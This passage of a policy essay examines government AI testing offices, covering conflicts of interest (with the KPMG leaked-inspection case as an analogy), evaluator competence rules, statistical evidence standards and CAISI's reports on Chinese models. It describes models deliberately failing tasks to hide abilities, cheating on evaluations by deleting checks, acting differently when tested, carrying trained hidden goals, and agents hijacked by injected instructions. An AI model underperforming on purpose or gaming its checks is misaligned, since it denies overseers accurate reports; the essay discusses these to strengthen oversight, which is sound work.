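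This was a standard secondment, and Buchanan was not testing models. But conflict rules mainly cover the secondee and the lending organisation, so they may not cover the investments of that organisation's donors. An AI office could ask secondees to disclose who funds their employer as well as who pays their salary.

Guest researchers may be the largest gap in the safeguards against conflicts of interest. In December 2025, NIST invited experts to work with CAISI and offered "guest researcher arrangements". Guests usually stay on their own employer's payroll and don't become federal employees, so the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, which applies to employees, usually doesn't cover them. Any restrictions must therefore come mainly from the agreement the guest signs. The invitation gave no conflict-of-interest terms and did not exclude people from the companies being tested. It isn't publicly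 clear whether any guest has worked on a model evaluation.

### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Each year its inspectors re-examine some of a large firm's audits, and the firm isn't supposed to know far in advance which ones they will choose. KPMG, one of the four biggest firms, had a high rate of failings in these inspections and had made improving a priority.

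In 2015, KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Sweet told his new supervisors that he had taken confidential materials with him, and he revealed which clients' audits the board planned to inspect that year, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announcement *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*. The materials also included the board's criteria for choosing audits and the areas its inspectors planned to focus on. The SEC found that his superiors encouraged him to share them.

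Sweet still had a source at the board, an inspector named Cynthia Holder. When KPMG offered Holder a job too, she took more information before leaving the board, as economia's *KPMG director banned for life* recounts. Her former colleague Jeffrey Wada, whom the board had passed over for promotion, then became the source and sent her the list of inspections for 2016.

Three KPMG partners, David Middendorf, Thomas Whittle and David Britt, used the list to start what the indictment called a stealth programme. KPMG staff went back over the audits the inspectors were going to examine, after the firm had issued its reports on them. They improved the paperwork and in some cases did audit work that nobody had done at the time.

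In January 2017, Wada passed on a preliminary list for the new year. He also gave Holder his CV and asked her to help him get a job at KPMG, according to the Department of Justice. Whittle wanted to be sure that the final list would follow. In February, Wada texted Holder, "I have the grocery list", and gave her all the final selections. The partners agreed to alert the people running those audits. Someone inside KPMG reported the leak that month, and the firm told the regulators and dismissed those involved.

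A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada in March 2019. Middendorf received a year and a day in prison, and Wada received nine months. That June, KPMG admitted wrongdoing in its civil case. It agreed to pay $50 million and hire an independent consultant (ThinkAdvisor, *KPMG to Pay $50 Million to SEC for Using Stolen Watchdog Data*, 2019). Its staff had also cheated on training exams by sharing answers and manipulating results. An earlier SEC order had required those exams (Debevoise, *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data*, 2019).

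The criminal cases later collapsed. Prosecutors had charged wire fraud, which requires the theft of money or property. In 2022, a federal appeals court held in a separate case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that advance knowledge of a regulator's plans was not government property. According to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, the government then conceded that it had not proved the inspection information was property either, and in December 2023 the court sent the case back so that prosecutors could drop it. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reported that the convictions of Holder, Sweet, Whittle and Britt, who had pleaded guilty, were also thrown out. KPMG's civil settlement remained in place.

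### Leaked test questions

A developer that had a testing office's questions could do what KPMG did with the lists. It could train its model to refuse the office's requests for help with a pathogen but still answer similar ones. The office would then report a strong safeguard because its questions no longer represented what real users might ask. A developer could also hide a dangerous ability by training the model to fail the office's tasks.

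Testers try to keep models from seeing test questions in advance. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, built under a joint research agreement with CAISSI. Scale's head of policy said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the models had never seen the questions and that Scale was withholding the data. NIST has also started a wider programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

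Joint research increases the number of people who know the test questions. Scale also does business with AI developers, and Meta, itself an AI developer, bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025. Nobody has alleged a leak, but someone who knew these facts would want to know who at Scale can see the questions and whether Meta can. CAISSI should have an answer ready before it uses the test on a Meta model.

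A developer may not need an informant to learn the secret test questions. Closed models usually run on their developer's computers, so a tester who types in a secret question sends it to the company being tested. Scale tried DualChem on about 30 leading models. A question may be safe to use only once unless a contract prevents the company from keeping it or the office runs the model on government machines.

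*Blaszczak* also suggests that prosecutors might struggle to punish an official who took an office's secret questions to a new employer, at least under the fraud laws they used against Wada. Trade secret law may give stronger protection to questions that a private company wrote, and separate laws cover classified questions. For other questions, the office should probably rely on signed confidentiality terms and limit how many questions any one tester can see. Before it next tests a developer that has hired one of its testers, the office should replace the questions that tester knew.

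### Whether strict rules would leave nobody to do the testing

The companies that build advanced models hold much of the knowledge of how to test them. An office that refused to hire their former staff would know less about training methods and might miss ways of hiding a fault. A long ban on returning to industry would also put off good candidates. These concerns are serious for CAISSI, which has far less money than its British counterpart.

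This is a good argument against excluding industry veterans altogether, but a weak one against temporarily barring each of them from testing a former employer's models. If an office had 24 technical staff who all joined within the past year, eight from each of three developers, excluding everyone from industry would leave nobody, while keeping testers off their former company's models would leave 16 people for every test. Staff also don't all have to come from developers, since CAISI has recruited biologists, security experts and measurement specialists too.

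Conflicts of interest are harder to manage when few people have the necessary expertise. If the only two people who can test a model's knowledge of toxins came from the company that built it, the office might let them design attacks while others choose which to run and score the answers. The office should disclose this arrangement in its report.

Keeping the office's head away from a former employer is harder still, because the head oversees every test. When Collin Burns lost the job, a Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction, according to Mitchell. With a published rule, Burns and the public would have known whether his past work for Anthropic and OpenAI disqualified him. If he had stayed, a deputy with no links to either company would have had to take charge of all work on both, and they are two of the most important developers.

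Under American banking law, a senior examiner who was in charge of examining a bank for at least two of their last 12 months on the job can't take a paid job there for a year after leaving, though they can join a different bank. A similar rule for lead testers would have little effect on most people's careers and would make it harder for a company to offer a job in return for a favorable report. It wouldn't stop leaks by current staff such as Wada, who was still at the PCAOB when he sent the lists.

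### The clearinghouse proposal

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body to act as an intermediary between AI developers and the private firms that evaluate them. It would accredit and oversee evaluators and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system, including new evaluators entering the market. Because the federal body would assign the evaluators, these developers couldn't shop around for a lenient one, and evaluators wouldn't have to please them to get more work.

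An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some reason to think that evaluators would report more accurately if the companies they test did not choose or pay them. Factories there had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 that when they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements, the auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that was actually over the limit. The factories also polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show how much random assignment achieved alone. Measurements of chimney smoke are also easier to repeat than attacks on a language model.

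Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that the country needs private evaluators partly because *Slaughter* has weakened the independence of federal agencies. But their clearinghouse would also be federal, and accrediting firms looks like an exercise of executive power. A president who controlled the clearinghouse's head could favour a friendly evaluator or assign a hostile one to a disliked company. Choosing evaluators by lot from a published list would make this harder, although a lottery would help little if only two firms on the list could test for biological risks.

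The PCAOB is an obvious comparison because Garcia and Siegel Singh cite company audits by firms that an independent board accredits. Its experience with KPMG suggests that the clearinghouse's own staff could misuse what they know, so they would need the same limits as the testers on job negotiations and access to test plans.

CAISSI could also ask the clearinghouse to assign an outside evaluator when CAISSI staff had helped build the safeguard being tested, or when too many of them had worked for the developer. But while the scheme is optional, a developer that dislikes its evaluator can leave. Congress could prevent this by requiring developers of the most capable models to take part and give the assigned evaluator access.

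## Staff competence and how to require it

A team with no ties to any developer can still get the wrong answer if nobody on it knows how to test a model. Its mistakes will mostly favour the developer. A tester who can't get a model to break into a computer may conclude that the model can't do it, and one who can't get past a safeguard may report that the safeguard is strong.

### What the Yellow Book requires

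GAO's Yellow Book defines competence as the knowledge, skills and abilities, gained from education and experience, that the work requires. Paragraph 4.02 requires managers to assign a team that collectively has this competence before work begins. Under this rule, an office testing for biological risks would need a biologist on the team before testing started. Each member must also be competent for his or her own role.

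Junior auditors who carry out procedures need only basic proficiency, because their work is supposed to involve little ambiguity. Supervisors need intermediate proficiency, and the directors who sign reports need advanced proficiency. The basic level fits AI testing poorly, because even the person who runs the model has to decide which tools to give it and when to retry a failed attempt.

Audit teams can bring in specialists for skills that auditors lack, but they should first confirm that the specialists are qualified. They can look at licences, reputation, previous work and knowledge of the field's technical standards, and should consider whether a conflict of interest could affect a specialist's judgment. If the audit turns up something surprising, they may need to assess the specialist again. GAO counts information technology experts as auditors, so an AI office's engineers would probably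 have to meet the full rules for auditors, while a virologist brought in for a week would be a specialist.

GAO's *Continuing Professional Education* requires auditors to complete 80 hours of training every two years, with at least 20 in each year. At least 24 of the 80 hours must concern government, government auditing or the particular environment of the audited body. The other 56 can cover anything that directly improves the auditor's professional expertise. Outside specialists are exempt, but specialists on the office's own staff who help carry out the audit must meet the requirement. Training in their own field counts towards the 24 hours, so an in-house biologist could use a course on protein design.

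These details come from the 2018 edition, but the 2024 revision appears to have kept them. GAO does not mention competence in its list of changes, and Graduate School USA's *Guiding Audit Supervisors in Understanding Key GAGAS Standards*, a course page on the 2024 edition, repeats the rules on collective competence and the 80 hours. Under the 2024 chapter on quality, GAO's *System of Quality Management*, an office should also take on work only if it has the capability, time and resources to do it.

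### Competence, credentials and independence

Credentials are sometimes weak evidence of competence. GAO warns that years of auditing experience may not show what an auditor has learned. A doctorate in microbiology shows that someone once mastered part of the field, but not that she can tell whether a chatbot's laboratory instructions would work. Credentials are most useful when the team knows too little to judge a specialist's competence on its own. They are least useful for judging whether someone can draw out a model's abilities, because that skill has no widely accepted licence or degree.

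Competence is also separate from independence. Suppose an office has three weeks to find out whether a model can break into a water plant's control system. It could assign the test to an expert who did similar work for the developer until last year, or to a good software engineer who has no links to any AI company but has never tested a model's hacking ability. With the engineer's setup, the model completes 6 of 40 tasks. With the expert's setup, which has better tools and lets the model recover from errors, it completes 22.

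The engineer's result is honest but badly wrong. If the office had hired only the expert and she had reported 6, though, nobody there could have told whether the model was weak or she had gone easy on her old employer. The Yellow Book requires both skill and independence, and having one doesn't make up for lacking the other. If the office takes the expert off the test and nobody else has her skills, the team doesn't meet paragraph 4.02 and shouldn't start the test.

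The expert's successes are much easier to trust than her failures, though, because the engineer can rerun a successful attack on a simulated plant and see it work. If she reports that the model can't break in, the office has to trust that she tried hard enough. It could therefore use her to show what the model can do, and have an independent expert from another agency or country retry the tasks she couldn't get the model to complete. If no such expert is available, the report should say that the model completed at least 22 tasks and draw no conclusion about the rest.

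### The skills an AI evaluation needs

Much of an evaluator's job is getting a model to perform as well as it can. Performance depends heavily on scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and chances to retry. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants a larger budget for CAISI, points out that evaluators have to experiment to find the most effective setup. They also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning, because the score alone doesn't show whether the model solved a problem by trying every possible answer or failed because the question was faulty.

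Testing agents, which are models that act on their own through software, also takes serious engineering. To test whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent, CAISI's staff built a copy of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, according to NIST. They also built a system that tries attacks on a model, keeps the ones that work best and varies them, because fixed tests often make models look more resistant to an adaptive attacker than they are.

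Statisticians have to work out how many trials a test needs and how far to trust its results. Specialists in biology or cyber security have to judge whether an answer that sounds expert would work in practice. CAISI gets some of this knowledge from other agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health, and has research agreements with outside groups such as RAND and SecureBio. Outside experts can fill gaps, but CAISI still needs someone on staff who knows enough to question them.

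Finally, testers have to handle secrets, including classified material, unreleased models and answers that could help someone make a weapon. In Britain, this can conflict with hiring from abroad. UK AISI can employ people of almost any nationality in technical posts and sponsor their visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. But standard security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the country, and the highest level usually requires ten, so a new arrival may be able to build a test but not be allowed to see its most sensitive results.

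### Training hours or practical tests

One objection to the 80-hour rule is that it measures attendance. GAO allows an hour of credit for every 50 minutes of participation in a qualifying course, conference session or webinar. On-the-job training and taking a professional exam earn no credit. An evaluator could spend a month learning from a colleague how to get better performance from a new model and receive no credit, yet receive full credit for a webinar they paid no attention to. Self-study is a partial exception, since credit for a course that ends in an exam can depend on passing.

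The objection is largely right, but requiring hours protects time for learning. An audit office can't excuse staff because of workload or budget, and auditors who are still short after a two-month grace period can't work on audits under the standard until they catch up. This protection would be valuable in a small AI office with a constant queue of models to test. It would also be practical, because the AI Security Institute already offers its staff five days off for learning, which, if the allowance is annual, is close to the 40 hours a year that GAO requires on average. The Yellow Book expects the hours in addition to a competent team, not as proof of competence, and suggests that offices check whether their training works.

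A practical test checks more directly whether someone can do the job. The office gives evaluators work with faults that only the examiner knows about. The examiner might change a scoring program so that it accepts some wrong answers, or train a small model to fail tasks it can do, and then see who notices. UK AISI gives technical applicants skills tests, such as coding exercises, but those test people only when they apply. NIST planned to release a "challenge kit" in September 2026, with data and a benchmark for forensic examiners who assess suspected deepfakes. An AI office could build something similar for its own staff.

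In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. A test like this therefore measures access as well as skill. In a UK AISI exercise the same year, a skilled team could not reliably identify models that others had trained to underperform. An office that graded its staff with such a model would learn more about the limits of current methods than about who was competent, so it should make sure that somebody can pass a test before using it.

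A short test can also fail a capable evaluator by chance. If she typically finds 80% of planted faults and the pass mark is 8 out of 10, she will fail about a third of the time. With 40 faults and a pass mark of 28, she will fail only about 4% of the time, while someone who typically finds half of the faults will pass less than 1% of the time. The test also needs plenty of sound results, or an evaluator who objects to everything will pass.

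Staff may also learn to spot the kinds of fault their own managers tend to plant in tests. CAISSI and UK AISI could reduce this by writing tests for each other. Practical tests are better for deciding who can do a particular job, while required training hours are better for making sure busy staff keep learning.

### A draft rule for one evaluation of biological risk

A competence rule could, for example, require the following people for an evaluation of whether a model could help someone with basic laboratory training produce a dangerous pathogen.

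| Role | What the person must have shown before the test begins |
|---|---|
| Lead evaluator | Has worked on three completed model evaluations and led at least one of them |
| Elicitation specialist, who draws out the model's full ability | In a timed trial on another model, came within five percentage points of the best known score without seeing how others had achieved it |
| Agent engineer | Has built a test environment that a colleague could rerun with consistent results, and has found faults planted in a scoring program |
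| Two biologists | Have each done relevant laboratory work in the past five years, and have correctly sorted at least 28 of 40 sample answers into workable and unworkable |
| Statistician | Has planned the number of trials for an earlier evaluation, and has found errors planted in a sample analysis |
| Information security lead | Holds the necessary clearance, and has passed an exercise in deciding who may see which results |

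Five conditions would go with the table.

1. The lead records the evidence for each person before anyone tests the model. If a role is empty, the office drops the part of the evaluation that depends on it and says so in the report, or doesn't start.
2. One person may fill two roles, but the biologist who writes a question can't be the only one to score the answers.
3. Borrowed specialists take the same practical tests as staff.
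4. The elicitation specialist repeats the trial every year, because methods that worked on last year's models may not work on new ones.
5. Managers check everyone's independence separately, and a good test score doesn't excuse a conflict of interest.

The rule doesn't require degrees, although the biologists would probably have them. It requires two biologists because nobody else on the team would notice a lone expert's mistakes. About half the sample answers should be workable, so that nobody can pass by calling them all unworkable. The pass marks are starting points, and an office should try them on people whose work it already trusts before relying on them.

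Under the American framework, evaluators may have 30 days or less with a model, which is too little time to write qualifying tests and have staff take them. The office would therefore have to keep a list of people who had already qualified, including some at other agencies. This would cost money even in months when no developer had a model ready.

### Budgets, headcount and pay

ABC News puts UK AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's $10 million. Transformer gives a lower ratio because it includes the federal technology loan, which brings CAISI's budget to $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

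IFP estimates that the American centre needs $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do everything the AI Action Plan asks of it. IFP is arguing for more money, but based its estimates partly on interviews at evaluation organisations and on staffing at UK AISI. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to the minimal figure. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who wants to write the centre into law, thinks it probably needs nearly $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

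The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports more than 100 technical staff. The American headcount is harder to establish. IFP budgets about $350,000 a year for each employee, including benefits and overheads, plus further sums for contracts and computing. Including all these costs, $15 million would pay for about 33 people and $10 million for about 22. The estimate of 33 roughly fits Transformer's report that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as its American counterpart. If each role in the draft rule went to a different person, the team would take up about a fifth of an office of 33.

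Federal pay limits make hiring harder. IFP's model assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. IFP argues that the centre must pay senior researchers more to compete with industry, where leading developers often offer research engineers over $300,000, excluding shares. NIST can exceed the ordinary limit through special posts for senior scientists and technical staff, or through the "excepted service", which has more flexible hiring rules. One Senate bill would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035, according to congress.wiki. Another proposal, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation through which companies and charities could fund fellowships at NIST, though developers might then be helping to pay the people who test their systems.

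UK AISI pays above ordinary civil service rates through a "technical talent allowance". IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, an undated copy of a UK AISI advert, offers senior researchers £125,000 to £145,000. The base salary is £68,770, so the allowance makes up more than half of the largest package. At $1.35 to the pound, that package would be worth about the same as the American salary in IFP's model. Britain's main advantage is therefore probably how many people it can afford to hire, more than how much it pays each of them.

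Job security also affects recruitment. At a congressional hearing, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked how the government could recruit technologists after firing so many in 2025, when those who remained were "very nervous about working in government", according to PYMNTS. The American centre has still attracted some excellent people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI and was the centre's head of AI safety in mid-2026. ABC News reports that the centre has also had departures.

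UK AISI has also lost senior scientists. Its careers page lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. In October 2026 the institute was inviting expressions of interest in the research director's post. Its technology chief, Jade Leung, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). With more than 100 technical staff, it has a better chance than CAISSI of replacing a specialist from within.

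The plan that Reuters described in October would move three senior officials to the White House. In an office of 33, that is almost a tenth of the staff, and it could include the only person able to do a particular job. An office can check for this risk by counting how many of its staff qualify for each role in a rule like the one above. If only one person qualifies for a role, the office should train a second before the first leaves.

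## What counts as good evidence in an AI evaluation

A skilled, independent tester can still claim more than the results support. If one model solves a few more hacking tasks than another, the cause may be luck, a poor choice of tasks or a setup that happens to suit one of the models. Auditors have to address explanations like these before they report a finding.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

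The Yellow Book requires performance auditors to obtain "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for their findings and conclusions. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. Appropriateness concerns the quality of the evidence and has three parts. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the question, valid if it gives a reasonable basis for measuring what the auditors mean to measure, and reliable if repeating the measurement would give a consistent result that others can verify.

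A large quantity of evidence doesn't make up for poor quality. A thousand chemistry exam questions won't show whether a model could guide a beginner through a reaction in a garage. Auditors with weak evidence can look for independent confirmation, narrow the question, or report the finding with its limits. An AI evaluation office can do the same, as long as it claims no more than the evidence supports.

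A model test is valid if it measures the ability named in the report. NIST warns that people often claim an ability, such as mathematical reasoning, when the test measured something narrower, such as accuracy on maths problems. A model can also make a score invalid by cheating, for example by finding the answers online or deleting the checks its program is failing. In a July 2026 entry in *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

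Evaluators also need to test a model under conditions that don't understate its abilities. UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes both measured ability and how fast the leading models appear to improve. Small details can also affect scores. When CAISI tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from the developer, Z.ai, that specified the answer format. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Models may also act differently when they detect that they are being tested.

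An evaluation is reliable if a second laboratory would get much the same result. That is less likely if the laboratories use different instructions, tools or budgets. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a common test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thinks these differences are the likely reason. A score therefore describes a model in a particular setup, and others cannot check it if the report leaves out that setup.

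### Twelve tasks solved against eighteen

Suppose an office gives two models 40 hacking tasks. The first solves 12 (30%) and the second solves 18 (45%), a lead of 15 percentage points. To see how much of that could be luck, a statistician estimates the standard error of the difference:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 21 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 36. If the office repeated the exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. This interval includes zero, so the second model could be slightly worse than the first, or far better.

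| Test | 95% interval for the second model's lead, in points | What a report may claim |
|---|---|---|
| 40 unrelated tasks | About −6 to 36 | The second model solved more of these tasks, but the test is too small to show which model is better |
| 400 unrelated tasks, same success rates | About 8 to 22 | The second model is better at tasks of this kind in this setup |
| 400 tasks in 100 groups of four related tasks | About 5 to 25 | The second model is better, but the size of its lead is less certain |
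| 40 unrelated tasks, ten runs each | About −1 to 31 | The second model is probably better, but the test doesn't settle it |

A finding of "no significant difference" between two models after 40 tasks doesn't show that they are equally good, and a report of that result could easily mislead a minister into thinking that the second model adds no danger. Even if a larger test shows that the second model is better at the tasks, whether that makes it more dangerous in the real world depends on how closely the tasks resemble real attacks.

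Related tasks provide less information than unrelated ones. If four tasks all depend on the same programming trick, a model that can use the trick will tend to solve all four. The table is based on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the results within each group of four. This increases the variance by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5, so 400 tasks provide about as much information as 160 unrelated ones.

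Repeating each task reduces the effect of chance in individual runs. It shows how reliably a model solves that task, but not how it would do on other tasks. The last row is calculated on the assumption that half of the variance comes from the choice of tasks and half from chance in each run. An office that counted the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would report an interval of 8 to 22, which is too narrow.

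The evidence an evaluation needs depends on the claim. According to Executive Gov, NIST's guidance on statistical models, AI 800-3, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. Repeated runs can measure the first fairly well, but a claim about hacking ability needs the second. NIST tried a more elaborate statistical method on 22 leading models and three common tests, and found that in many cases it estimates uncertainty more precisely.

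Because both models usually take the same tasks, the office can also compare them task by task. Suppose the second model solved all 12 tasks that the first solved, plus six more. If the models were equally good, all six disagreements would favour the same model only about 3% of the time, so even this small test would be fairly good evidence that the second is better. If instead the second solved nine tasks that the first missed but missed three that the first solved, the evidence would be much weaker. The totals are 12 and 18 in both cases, so the office should keep and report the result of each task.

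### How testing laboratories keep their results valid

ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard, goes further than the Yellow Book on measurement. To validate a new method (show that it works for its intended use), a laboratory can measure a sample whose true value it knows, compare the results with those of another method, or change the conditions slightly to see whether the result changes. An AI office has few samples with known values, but it can plant an ability or a weakness in a small model and check that the test detects it.

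Laboratories must also identify every significant source of uncertainty in a result. For a model test, these include the choice of tasks, random variation between runs, mistakes by the judge and the wording of the prompt. If the choice of tasks adds a standard error of 3 points and the wording of the prompt independently adds 4, the combined standard error is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, but many AI reports would give only the 3 points from the choice of tasks.

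The standard also requires checks after the method is in use. A laboratory may keep a sample and measure it every month to see whether its equipment has drifted. An AI office could similarly retest an old open-weight model, because the weights on its own machines stay the same. A closed model is less suitable because its developer can change it without notice.

Laboratories also have to compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can. In a typical exercise, an organiser sends each laboratory part of the same sample and compares the answers. One common score divides the difference between a laboratory's result and the reference value by their combined uncertainty. A score above 1 or below -1 means somebody made a mistake or understated the uncertainty.

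### Guidance from the international network and NIST

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government AI institutes from the EU and nine countries, including Britain and America. In July 2026 it finished its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators write down what they want to measure before they start, explain why their test measures it, and report the uncertainty. If a language model scores the answers, people should also score a representative sample. Evaluators should keep full logs and read some of them, especially those from failed runs.

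The guidance also warns against adjusting the prompts and tools until a model does well, then reporting its score on the same tasks, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests looking at two to five tasks first, tuning on 70–80% of the set, and saving the rest for the final score. With 40 tasks, that leaves at most 12 for the final test, and a score near 50% on 12 tasks has a margin of about 28 points either way. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a small office would do better to build a larger set or tune on other tasks.

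These practices cover much of what a laboratory does. For example, checking an automated judge against human judgments and reproducing some of the developer's published scores before testing begins are both forms of validation. But no accreditation body checks whether an evaluator follows the guidance.

NAAIMES limits its guidance to automated tests that others have already built. The guidance leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of people using a model and the interpretation of results, which together make up much of a government office's work. Many of the practices still apply to agents, and NAAIMES members plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

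In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported that the members agreed that evaluations should in principle be repeatable and that evaluators should describe each one separately. It listed as open questions how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, and how much to share about methods that could also help people misuse a model.

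NAAIMES built its guidance largely on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft on automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and described its practices as voluntary.

In November, NIST followed this with its draft on uplift. A typical uplift study is a randomised trial that compares people using the model with people using only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies and found problems at every stage. Practitioners are starting to build shared libraries of tasks to address these problems.

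An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a task, which the model's own score doesn't measure, but it needs many participants. If 30% of participants succeed without the model and 45% with it, researchers need about 160 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few offices could recruit 320 people with the right training and finish the study within the American framework's 30 days.

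### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published more about Chinese models than about any others. Its first report, in September 2025, covered several DeepSeek models. In 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with UK AISI.

| Model and date of report | Headline results |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models, September 2025 | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow an attacker's instructions |
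| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the leading American models, but cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven tests |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 32% on a test of writing software exploits, above GLM-5.2 but far below the leading American models |

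CAISI (2026) expressed the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in months by looking for an earlier American model with about the same ability. It measured ability with item response theory, a method borrowed from school exams. The method assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance of success depends only on θ − δ and is 50% when the two are equal. DeepSeek scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, on a scale where 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four.

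A single ability score doesn't show how results vary across tests. DeepSeek did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on one of the two science tests. It did much worse on abstract reasoning (46% against 63%), on hacking (32% against 46%) and on PortBench, a test of moving programs between programming languages (44% against 60%). CAISI gave each of five fields equal weight, but a user who mainly wants help with mathematics might reasonably weight them differently. The 95% margin of 28 points on DeepSeek's score doesn't account for the choice of fields.

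By DeepSeek's own figures, its model was roughly level with American models released about two months before, whereas CAISI put the gap at eight months. The difference could mean that DeepSeek had chosen flattering tests or that CAISI had chosen unflattering ones. CAISI guarded against the second possibility by committing to its tests before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science test to rule out a fault in its own setup.

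A set of tests chosen in advance can still be poor. CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps it private, so outsiders can't inspect it. The abstract reasoning test is more persuasive because an independent foundation wrote it and DeepSeek still did badly. The evidence would be better still if UK AISI examined PortBench and ran it separately.

The comparisons of safeguards are harder to interpret. In the report on GLM-5.2, CAISI tested American models with their developers' filters and Chinese models without any added filters. This matches how people would use the models if they ran the Chinese ones on their own computers. But CAISI warned that Z.ai's online service might give different results, so the report doesn't show how that service compares with ChatGPT.

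The comparison also mixes nationality with openness, because the Chinese models in the safeguard tests were open-weight and the American ones were closed. As CAISI points out, anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. That is just as true of American open-weight models. To find out whether Chinese developers take less care, CAISI would have to compare their models with American open-weight models of similar ability.

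For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters, which are on in the versions sold to the public. That makes sense for measuring the most a model can do, but the results may overstate how far ahead the American models are in ordinary use. CAISI disclosed this choice, so readers can allow for it.

Politicians have made stronger claims than the measurements support. When the 2025 report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. In June 2026, Republican senator Budd praised CAISI's research for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Budd, 2026). A high attack success rate is a good reason to be careful with a model, but it doesn't show that every use of the model is unsafe or that the developer's nationality explains the rate.

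CAISI's framing has become more even. The title of its 2025 announcement included the phrase "Finds Shortcomings and Risks", while its 2026 reports have neutral titles and include results favorable to Chinese developers. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and reported that none of 31 publicly known attacks had hijacked it. CAISI also printed the developer's claims beside its own results, so readers can see where the two disagree.

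### Whether a national mandate biases sound measurements

CAISI's duty to promote American AI extends to its role in the network that writes evaluation guidance. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI as an advocate for "U.S. interests" there. Under the Yellow Book, such a loyalty can be a bias threat.

A government has good reasons to ask how far behind its rivals are, and evaluators can answer that question honestly even if it was chosen for political reasons. But an administration that wants to announce American dominance would not welcome a finding that a Chinese model had caught up.

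Fixed tests and published errors protect the scores fairly well, but not the choice of which scores to publish. CAISI has run dozens of evaluations, but those in NIST's list of the centre's updates since June 2025 are of models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, and none is mainly of an American model. Reports on Chinese models continued to appear even after the June restrictions on publication. Someone who read only these reports would learn a lot about the weaknesses of Chinese safeguards and much less about American ones, even if every number were correct.

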